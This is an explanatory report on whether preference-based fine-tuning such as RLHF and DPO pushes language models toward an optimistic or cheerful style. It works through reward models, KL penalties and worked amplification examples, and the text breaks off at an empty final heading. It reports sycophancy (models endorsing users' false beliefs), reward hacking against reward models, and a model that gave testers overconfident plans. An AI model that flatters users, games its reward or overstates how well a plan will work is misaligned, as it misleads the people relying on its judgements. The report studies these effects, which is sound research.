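# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback give language models a characteristic style, such as optimism?

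## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what is a stylistic bias?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came to wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Raters read whole answers, so their judgements can reflect style, such as length or confidence, as well as content. If they tend to prefer a certain style, the model may learn that too. This report asks whether this gives models a characteristic style, especially a cheerful or optimistic one.

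"Optimistic" can mean several things. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot about the odds of winning a grant, and the fund's records show that 30 of every 100 similar applications succeed. The chatbot might answer:

> About 30 per cent of applications like yours get funded and about 70 per cent do not. The decision takes three months.

Or it might answer:

> What an exciting project! About 30 per cent of applications like yours get funded and about 70 per cent do not. The decision takes three months. Good luck!

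The facts are the same and the tone is different. Tone is the emotional colour of a text, and it has two dimensions: valence, which runs from negative to positive, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. The second answer is higher on both. They can also move separately. A soothing message is positive and calm, while an alarmed warning is negative and excited. Now take a third answer:

> About half of applications like yours get funded. The decision takes three months.

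This one is as flat in tone as the first, but it is the only one of the three that is wrong. It shows optimistic judgement, which means rating a good outcome as likelier, or a piece of work as better, than the evidence warrants. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), a benchmark of the probability estimates that language models give, starts from psychologists' definition of optimism in people, which is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. That definition does not involve wording. Judgements can also be checked in a way that tone cannot. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives a startup a 70 per cent chance of success and a 15 per cent chance of failure. These add up to 85 per cent instead of 100, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong, although the sum alone does not show which.

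Optimistic framing lies between the two. It presents the same facts so that the favourable side stands out. For example, "three in ten applications like yours win, which is a real chance" frames a record favourably, while "seven in ten fail" frames the same record unfavourably. Either framing can be written in a dry or a bubbly tone. Framing is sometimes hard to separate from judgement, because a reader could take "a real chance" to mean 30 per cent or 60.

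Tone and judgement can even pull in opposite directions. The RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's textbook, contrasts two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply opens with "You'll be fine" and tells the person to stop overthinking. The warm reply calls the stress a normal reaction, then suggests one practice run followed by rest. It is the blunt reply that makes the optimistic forecast. The warm one never promises that the talk will go well. (The two replies also give slightly different advice, so they are not a clean test of tone. For that, researchers need a counterfactual pair, meaning two answers with the same content that differ in one feature of style.)

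### How developers turn a language model into an assistant

Every assistant starts as a base model, which is trained only to predict how a text continues. The RLHF Book compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in internet gambling law and what looks like a stray search query. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, produced only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. The difference comes from post-training, which is all the training done after the base model is built.

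Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate example answers, using the same word-by-word prediction objective as in pretraining. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose pattern later training methods followed, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. The model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it, and it can also pick up the style of whoever wrote the examples.

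Next, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. This is plausible, since most people can tell which of two summaries they prefer without being able to write a good one. But the rater's choice shows only that answer A was preferred to answer B, not whether A was preferred because it was more accurate or because it was nicer to read.

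Raters cannot judge every answer the model will write during training, so developers fit a reward model to the choices they have. This is typically the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

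Suppose the reward model gives the excited grant answer a score of 2.4 and the flat one 2.0. The difference is 0.4, and sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.60, so the formula predicts that raters will choose the excited answer 60% of the time. Scores of 102.4 and 102.0 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. If a rater chose the excited answer, the loss on that pair is 0.51. If the rater chose the flat one, the loss is 0.91, and training on that comparison changes the scores more.

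The two grant answers, however, state the same facts and differ only in excitement. If raters choose the excited one 60 times in 100, a reward model that fits their choices has to score it about 0.4 points higher, even if no rater intended this. The figure doesn't describe any particular rater, either. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, stress that reward models pool the choices of many crowdworkers, and they treat the result as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values. A pooled 60 per cent could mean that every rater slightly prefers exclamation marks, or that 60 raters in 100 always choose them and the other 40 always reject them.

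The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The model writes answers to a further set of prompts (about 31,000 in InstructGPT's case), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers do not simply maximise the score, though. The standard objective, as Rafailov and colleagues set it out, is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

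where x is the prompt and y the answer. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving: a large β keeps the model close to where it began. There are two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without some restraint the language model might collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. But the penalty covers drift of every kind and contains no special term for tone. A modest preference for excitement can survive it, and under some conditions can grow into a much stronger habit in the trained model.

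### What else goes by the name of RLHF

Few current assistants come out of exactly this sequence. One common variation is direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution. Under that solution, an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, namely the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that extra term, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry formula:

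P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is the starting model. Developers can now train the language model directly on the comparisons. Each step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The adjustments are largest where the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Because the choices are of the same kind as before, a preference for a certain style can enter the model this way too.

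In another variation, a language model replaces the human rater and compares the answers using a rubric written by people. Any stylistic bias then comes from the judging model and the rubric, and the judging model may have acquired its own bias from earlier preference training.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not need comparisons. The model works on problems where a program can verify the result, such as mathematics with a known answer, and receives a reward for getting it right. The reward does not depend on whether the solution sounds gloomy or cheerful, so any effect on the model's tone must be indirect.

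Developers now combine these methods in quite different proportions. According to the RLHF Book, the Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then a short stage of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 checkable prompts. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relies mostly on checkable problems and adds preference-based reward models towards the end, mixed with more reasoning tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT: supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers from people or existing models, then reinforcement learning on a mix of signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI wrote it after an update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and praise its users. Some developers, such as Anthropic, give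 less detail. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states the aim of post-training, an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's published constitution, and mentions separately that crowd workers still carry out "preference selection".

People now use the term "RLHF" loosely. The RLHF Book notes that in everyday use it stands for several overlapping approaches, and people often apply it to post-training as a whole. This matters for interpreting the evidence. If a finished chat model is more cheerful than its base model, that tells us something about post-training, but it doesn't establish whether the preference-based part was responsible, because the chat model has also been trained to imitate many example answers.

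Comparing two stages of post-training comes closer to an answer. In an appendix to the textbook, Lambert prints two replies to the question of what RLHF is, one from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning alone and one from the same line of models after DPO. The first is four paragraphs of plain prose. The second gives similar information at greater length, with numbered points and bulleted lists. Neither is especially cheerful, but both end hopefully: the first mentions promising results in many fields, and the second describes researchers working on the remaining problems. One prompt proves very little, but in this case the extra formatting appeared after preference training, while the hopeful ending was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Raters may have indirectly influenced even that ending, since Tülu 3's example answers came largely from other models,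 including GPT-4o, that had themselves undergone preference training.

### When a manner counts as a bias

A stylistic bias is a systematic tendency to write in a way that the content does not call for. Every answer has a style, so having one is not in itself a bias. Lambert objects to dismissing RLHF as "just style transfer", arguing that style is closely tied to the information itself and that a model that is more enjoyable to use has value for that reason alone. These points seem right, but they don't rule out bias. A model that uses numbered lists for both six-step instructions and yes-or-no questions has a bias, because the lists help readers only with the instructions.

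A stylistic bias has to be systematic, so a single gushing reply does not establish one. It does not have to be positive, since a model that answers good and bad news in the same subdued voice has a stylistic bias, as does one that congratulates everybody.

The harder part of the definition is deciding what the content calls for. Judgements can often be checked against an external standard, such as the fund's record of 30 successes in 100, but tone usually has no such standard. Many people would say that a panicking speaker's message calls for warmth, while some would prefer the blunt reply. Researchers therefore mostly look at differences, for example between the same model before and after a stage of training. Such a difference shows that the model's manner has changed, but not which version was right.

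A stylistic bias such as optimism may appear in three places. The most visible is the wording of the answer, which may include exclamation marks and words of encouragement.

It may also appear in the model's judgements, such as a probability, a mark for an essay or a view on whether a plan will work. In a recent case from the same Anthropic system card, experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on biology tasks reported that it presented optimistic initial plans and assured them that practical obstacles were not an issue. It readily revised the plans when they challenged them. This is a fault of judgement, however the plans are worded. The testers' reports do not show which part of training it came from.

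The third place is the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that many current models produce while working towards an answer. With the grant question, a model might write there that the project sounds strong and the topic is timely, never mention that 70 in 100 applications fail, and conclude that the odds are even. The researcher could then receive the flat third version above, which has no cheerful language for an editor to remove.

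## How does a slight preference for a style become a strong habit?

How much training can amplify a small preference among raters depends largely on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and we can calculate the exact amount with a little algebra.

Take two possible answers to the same prompt, A and B, and suppose the model has already reached the best balance between reward and penalty. Moving a sliver of probability from B to A would change the average reward in proportion to r(A) − r(B). It would also change the penalty, in proportion to β times the difference between log[π(A)/π₀(A)] and log[π(B)/π₀(B)], where π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one. These two effects must cancel, because otherwise a further small move would improve the total. The same holds for every pair of answers, and only one set of probabilities satisfies all these conditions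 at once:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This is the target of DPO as well as RLHF. To compare two kinds of answer, it is easier to work with odds:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose raters see pairs of answers with the same content and choose the one with an upbeat opening 57% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of about 0.3. Suppose also that the starting model writes an upbeat opening 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, so the new odds are about 5 to 1.

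| β | Multiplier on the odds | Upbeat openings after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99% |

The raters are the same in all four rows. At β = 1, the model opens cheerfully less often than the raters would choose, and at β = 0.05 it almost always opens cheerfully.

The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is small when the style is already fairly common. As Lambert explains, this kind of KL penalty counts only the answers that the trained model gives, so the model can concentrate on one kind and ignore the others. Going from 20% to 100% upbeat openings adds a KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.6. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.08 points, while the extra reward is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 points. Adopting a rare style requires a larger divergence. If the starting model wrote an upbeat opening once in 1,000 answers, training at β = 0.1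 would raise the share only to about 2%.

Values of β this small are normal. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 can therefore be a weak penalty in one training setup and a strong one in another.

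The worked example also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, that upbeat and flat answers are equal in everything else it scores, and that training reaches the optimum. The second assumption can be relaxed. Other qualities can vary as long as they vary in the same way among upbeat and flat answers, because they then cancel out of the odds. Training often misses the optimum, in either direction. A developer who stops early gets a weaker habit than the formula predicts. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, argues that a small β can also make training overshoot. If the model can't represent the ideal distribution, training tends to settle on a narrow set of high-reward answers.

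Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If only style affects the score, the program keeps an upbeat answer whenever the sample contains one. When each answer has a 20% chance of being upbeat, this happens with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 59% for n = 4 and 97% for n = 16. These percentages are the same whether the reward model scores upbeat answers higher by 0.001 or by 0.3.

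Real reward models also score content, which greatly weakens the effect. Suppose the other qualities of an answer add random variation to its score with a standard deviation of 1, about three times the gap. Best-of-4 then produces upbeat openings about 25% of the time, and best-of-16 about 29%. The higher figures for best-of-n therefore depend heavily on the assumption that only style affects the score.

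### When does training strengthen a habit?

The most careful treatment of this question concerns sycophancy rather than tone. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. At the optimum,

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

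where the covariance is over answers from the starting model. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their formulas look slightly different.) Agreement grows exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with a high exponential weight. Because g takes only two values, the change also equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights exp(r/β) of agreeing and correcting answers. The same formula reproduces the upbeat openings: 0.2 × 0.8 × (20.1 − 1) / 4.8 is about 0.63, which takes the share from 20% to 83%. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user, so a model that is sure of its facts has little agreement for training to amplify.

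When optimisation is weak, meaning β is large, the condition reduces to a simpler one called the mean-gap condition. Agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues trace it to the raters. The comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The relevant measure is the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, this average equals the reward gap. If the fit is poor, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on the error. Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

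Even if raters usually prefer agreement, though, training may not make the model more agreeable. Suppose that in 95% of mixed pairs raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and that in the other 5% the agreeing answer is so absurd that they reject it 9,999 times in 10,000. Overall they choose agreement 57% of the time, the same figure as for the upbeat openings. But the average log-odds of choosing agreement is about −0.08, so weak optimisation would make the model slightly less agreeable.

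To see how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken hint to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the corrections did on most of the rest. Best-of-n sampling produced more agreement as n grew on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the supervised model it came from, although only one such pair was compared.

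Some of the reward models' apparent preference for agreement in this experiment could be a preference for warmth. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing the model either to support the user's stance or to put accuracy first, but they did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. They acknowledge that the reward models may partly have been responding to an "encouraging" style.

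### Does the argument carry over to tone?

The covariance formula works for any bounded measure of an answer, so it applies to whether an answer opens cheerfully, or to a score for its valence, as well as to whether it agrees with the user. Training may amplify tone even more easily than agreement. A reward model that rewards accuracy will often penalise agreement with a false belief, whereas a cheerful opening can be added to a correct answer without making it less accurate.

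But the direction in which the tone moves depends on what raters and reward models favour, which has to be measured and can't be derived from the formula. If raters slightly prefer a subdued manner, the same exponent will make the model strongly subdued.

Tone can also change when nobody has a preference about it. If the starting model's cheerful answers happen to be more complete, they will earn higher rewards, and cheerfulness will spread along with completeness. Conversely, an average preference for cheerfulness does not guarantee a cheerful model under strong optimisation. Suppose every upbeat answer scores 0.3, while flat answers score 0 except for one in 100 that is superb and scores 3. At β = 1, the share of upbeat answers rises from 20% to 22%. At β = 0.1, where optimisation is stronger, nearly all answers are superb flat ones and the upbeat ones almost disappear. Shapira and colleagues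 give a general version of this example.

The biggest difference between the formula and real training is probably that the formula treats each prompt separately. An ideally trained model could be cheerful about a birthday and sober about a funeral, if raters wanted that. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so a manner that earns rewards on thousands of everyday requests might spread to prompts where raters would dislike it. The covariance result doesn't show whether this happens.

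### Training a model to be cheerful on purpose

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) directly rewarded GPT-2, an early language model, for a positive tone. They gave the model short excerpts from books and had it write the next 24 tokens, or word pieces. Raters picked the best of four continuations, with instructions to reward "positive and happy" ones. After the model was trained on about 5,000 of these choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 86%). Training on 20,000 choices worked no better.

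The samples illustrate what the model learned. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model continued with ordinary dialogue, such as an offer of help. All three of the trained model's continuations included a smile, and one also mentioned twinkling eyes.

In a related experiment, the researchers replaced the raters with a classifier that distinguished positive from negative Amazon reviews. This gave them a known reward, so they could use the exponential formula to estimate the best possible trade-off between reward and drift from the starting model, and compare it with the training results. After 2 million practice continuations the model was well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. Letting the model drift further brought higher rewards but less natural text. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to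 the one trained on the classifier in 77% of cases, so language that the classifier scored as positive was a poor substitute for what people wanted in a story.

In these experiments, a few thousand comparisons gave a model a cheerful tone. The researchers had asked the raters to favour cheerful text, so the experiments don't show that ordinary preference training has the same effect. The paper's summarisation experiments come closer to showing an unintended habit. The researchers told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. With training, the share of news summaries that began with the article's first three words rose from 10% to 78%. The raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check.

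### When the reward stops tracking what raters want

In the example of the upbeat openings, the reward model correctly captured the raters' slight preference. Overoptimisation is a different problem, in which training raises the score past the point where it still reflects what people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, higher scores usually go with better answers. Later, the model starts to produce text unlike anything the raters compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. The score can then depend mostly on surface features that went along with good answers in the reward model's training data, such as length or politeness. Wang and colleagues add that such features are easier to produce than better content.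 A reward model that learned from ordinary answers that a warm opening is slightly better has no data on an answer with five warm openings, and may well score it higher still.

The best-known story about an overoptimised tone comes from Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. While Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, his team reportedly overoptimised a GPT model by accident against a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's text ended up describing a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

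The evidence for this is thin. *Mysteries of mode collapse* presents it as an anecdote that Christiano told janus, introduces it with "something like this", and includes no samples or measurements. The team had tested only prompts from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. The story is at least plausible, because Christiano also co-authored the 2019 paper, which rewarded positive sentiment on excerpts from books. But the post doesn't specify whether the model in the story came from that project, and the samples in the paper's main text contain no weddings. If the story is accurate, it describes what happens when developers optimize a model much too hard for a sentiment reward, and it isn't evidence about how a normally trained assistant behaves.

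### What happens to the less popular style

Even with a perfect reward model, RLHF can fail to preserve minority preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, begin with a case in which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, giving the majority's answer every time earns the highest average reward. They call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the model practically disregards what the minority prefers.

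A penalty reduces this effect but doesn't make the trained model's answers proportional to the raters' preferences. At β = 1, the trained model matches the raters' split only if the starting model gave both answers equally often. If the starting model gave one answer 99% of the time and raters were evenly divided, the trained model would still give it 99% of the time. Such imbalances occur in practice. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model's relative probabilities for the two were often close to 0 or 1. Developers normally use smaller values of β, which also increase the majority's advantage exponentially. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, an 80% majority at β = 0.1 becomes 99.9999% of the trained model's answers.

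Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty merely counteracts. The second explanation seems more accurate to the extent that removing the penalty makes the collapse worse. But Slocum and colleagues rightly point out that a single number in the penalty, β, controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. They propose two separate settings, so that a developer can increase variety without also keeping the model closer to its starting point.

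Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories were well written, but the doctor often had the same name and the same relationship to the patient. Raters probably didn't care much about the doctor's name. Slocum and colleagues also point out that if raters are nearly indifferent between two synonyms, an optimally trained model can still use one of them almost every time.

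Some collapse is desirable. If raters disagree because of careless mistakes, a model that always gives the majority's answer filters out noise, and Slocum and colleagues accept that this can improve quality. Raters in their dataset disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that was probably noise. Whether collapse is desirable for tone depends on whether the 57% reflects a mild preference that all raters share or a firm split between them. If raters are firmly split, the 43% who want a plain opening will almost never get one.

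A model can become narrow or repetitive without RLHF. *Mysteries of mode collapse* is mostly about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same answer each time it was asked a question like "are bugs real?" The post attributed this to RLHF, but janus later added a correction after learning that OpenAI had trained the model differently. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that text-davinci-002 was more prone to collapse than models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied outputs than base models. Human preferences had also shaped text-davinci-002, however, because OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. That procedure resembles best-of-n sampling followed by imitation, and it can pass on a preference for a certain style without reinforcement learning.

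## How is tone measured, and how is a change traced to training?

Researchers could argue about text-davinci-002 because they saw what the model wrote but not how OpenAI trained it. To trace a tone to one kind of training, they need a way to score tone and a version of the model from before that training.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and AI judges

The simplest way to measure tone is with a word list. VADER, a widely used one, holds about 7,500 words and symbols, each with an average human rating from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). A program looks up the words in a text, adjusts their ratings for negations, intensifiers and exclamation marks, and adds the ratings into a sum S. It reports what share of the text is positive, negative and neutral. It also reports a compound score between −1 and +1, calculated as S/√(S² + 15).

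Scoring with a word list takes little compute and always gives the same text the same score, but it ignores most of the context. In the flat answer about the grant, VADER counts the "like" in "applications like yours" as a positive word. "The drug cut the risk of death" is good news, yet "risk" and "death" both lower its score. The compound score also depends on length. An answer whose ratings add up to 4 scores 0.72, while one five times as long with the same mix of words scores 0.98. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), which applied VADER to a language model's feedback on students' work, warns that the tool is established for short texts and may miss nuances of tone in feedback. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results reduces the effect of length but still ignores most of the context.

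A trained classifier takes in whole passages, so it can tell the two uses of "like" apart. Varastehnezhad, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Mental Health*, used such classifiers on 2,880 answers that eight chatbots gave to questions about depression, anxiety and stress. One classifier, which had been trained on about 124 million tweets, outputs probabilities for negative, neutral and positive that add up to 1. These measure the classifier's confidence, not the strength of the feeling, so a mildly pleasant text can score 0.9 for positive if it is unmistakably pleasant.

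Classifiers can also score the topic instead of the tone. Answers about anxiety got an average fear score of 0.974, presumably because they discussed fear and not because they sounded frightened. The average optimism score ranged from 0.592 to 0.716 across the eight chatbots and from 0.554 to 0.755 across the three conditions asked about, so the subject of the question affected the score more than the choice of chatbot. Comparisons between models are therefore only fair if the models answer the same questions. The averages for gratitude and disapproval are identical for all eight chatbots, which looks like a copying error.

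Other classifiers score text for valence (how positive it is) and arousal (how excited it is). Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, trained one on texts rated by people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people, it reached 0.79 for valence but only 0.55 for arousal, so findings about excitement are less reliable than findings about positivity. They used it to select preference pairs for DPO, to train a model to write at whatever valence the user requests. Requested and measured valence had a correlation of 0.94, but when they requested the maximum of +1, the model reached only about 0.19. Reporting only correlations, or only the direction of a change, would hide this shortfall. Because the same classifier had selected the training data, Kim and Khalid repeated the measurement with a second classifier that was not used in training, and got the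 same result.

Researchers can also ask a language model to judge tone, a flexible method whose results depend heavily on the instructions. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for a sentiment score from 0 to 5, where 5 means that the answer conveys "optimism and positive emotion". The score therefore combines optimism with positive emotion, which this report treats separately. The prompt also omits the question being answered, so the score can't reflect whether a cheerful tone is appropriate. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), which used Llama 3.3 70B to extract sentiment from news articles, cautions that its variable is "Llama-extracted sentiment", which excludes anything a human reader would notice but Llama misses.

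The worst problem with AI judges is that they may share the bias under study, since most are themselves chat models. If preference training has also led a judge to rate gushing answers as neutral, the study will miss the effect.

None of these instruments detects optimistic judgement, which takes other methods, such as asking for the probabilities of both success and failure.

### A test on seven levels of flattery

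*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset of graded examples on which a word list and an AI judge can be compared. A language model wrote a neutral answer to each prompt, then rewrote it three times, making it more sycophantic each time. It also rewrote the neutral answer three times in the opposite direction, giving seven levels from −3 to +3. The style measurements cover 25 prompts, or 175 answers.

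| Level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER positive score | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Rate of hedging words | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Length in tokens | 351 | 396 | 412 | 454 | 431 | 394 | 370 |
| Judge: sycophancy (−10 to 10) | −9.2 | −8.5 | −5.8 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Judge: positive sentiment (0 to 4) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
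| Judge: politeness (0 to 4) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

VADER's positive score roughly doubles from the lowest level to the highest, and hedging nearly disappears. Answers are longest in the middle, so length can't explain either change. VADER's score hardly changes above level +1, even though the flattery becomes absurd (one answer at level +3 begins "Dearest Supreme Being"). The judge's scores don't distinguish the top levels either, because they are already close to the maximum.

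Bohacek and colleagues conclude that style shifts only modestly across the levels, and that the dataset therefore captures behaviour more than surface style. The VADER scores fit that conclusion, but the judge's scores don't. The judge's score for positive sentiment covers the entire scale, while its score for conforming to the user's beliefs rises only from 0.3 to 1.7 and then falls back to 1.0. By the judge's scores, the levels differ much more in flattery and cheer than in agreement, so a detector built on this dataset might respond largely to tone.

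The two instruments give conflicting results on politeness. The rate of polite words triples between level −3 and level +3, but the judge's politeness score peaks at the neutral level and then drops almost to zero. The grovelling answers probably contain many polite words without being polite.

The judge also gave the neutral answers an average sycophancy score of 6.0, when a score near 0 would be expected. Bohacek and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is sycophantic by default. It could also mean that the judge's scores run too high, and only human ratings could settle which explanation is right. Repeating the judgements would not help, because a judge can make the same error every time. When the researchers had the judge score the same answers five times, the scores varied by up to about one point on average, depending on the randomness setting, but the ranking of the levels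 stayed nearly the same.

### Comparing a base model with its chat model

Even if the scoring works, it is hard to compare a base model with the chat model made from it by asking both the same questions, because the base model has never learned the chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Given a question, it may add more questions, change the subject or repeat one sentence over and over. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tried two true base models on Czech texts, and neither produced usable results.

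A recent base model's pretraining data may also include many chatbot transcripts. If the model already writes a little like ChatGPT, the comparison will understate the effect of post-training. Milička and colleagues therefore included davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model that they describe as the last one trained without text from earlier language models.

One remedy for the format problem is to have both models continue a text instead of answering a question. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared each continuation with the author's own. They scored grammar and vocabulary, but the design could also be used to measure tone. Their baseline, which many studies lack, is the difference between the first and second halves of the human texts. People's style drifts as they write, so a model's drift means little unless it is larger. The base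 version of Llama 3.1 405B drifted about as much as the human authors. Most instruction-tuned models drifted further, and they had to be told explicitly to continue the text because they otherwise tended to summarise or rate it.

That instruction is itself a difference between the two conditions. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, tested how much it matters. They took 500 openings from essays, news, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. The base models continued the openings as plain text. The chat models received a request to write such a piece, with the words "Begin with:" and the first 50 tokens of the opening. The researchers removed the shared opening from the results, kept only continuations within 20% of the human text's length, and filtered out broken base-model outputs. Pangram,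 a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the chat models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. When Anand and colleagues gave three chat models the same plain prompt as their base models, the gaps were 51, 31 and 90 percentage points. So the prompt format explains part of the difference, but far from all of it. (A detector measures how recognisable a style is, which is not the same as how positive it is.)

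*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also used plain completions, with multiple-choice questions ending in "The answer is (". This changed both the wording and the format, so the researchers ran the chat model again with the new wording in the model's usual format to hold the wording fixed.

In a related method, called prefilling, the researcher writes the first words of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) prefilled an empty reasoning section to make reasoning models answer directly. If much of a chat model's cheerfulness comes in first sentences such as "What an exciting project!", a prefilled opening would remove what a study of tone is meant to measure. It would be safer to run chat models both with and without prefilling.

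Researchers can also compare models without having them generate text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models by the probability they gave to recorded human responses. A researcher could apply the same approach to a counterfactual pair by measuring how much more likely the cheerful version of an answer is than the flat one, before and after training. This works even for a base model that can't hold a conversation.

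### Comparing checkpoints within post-training

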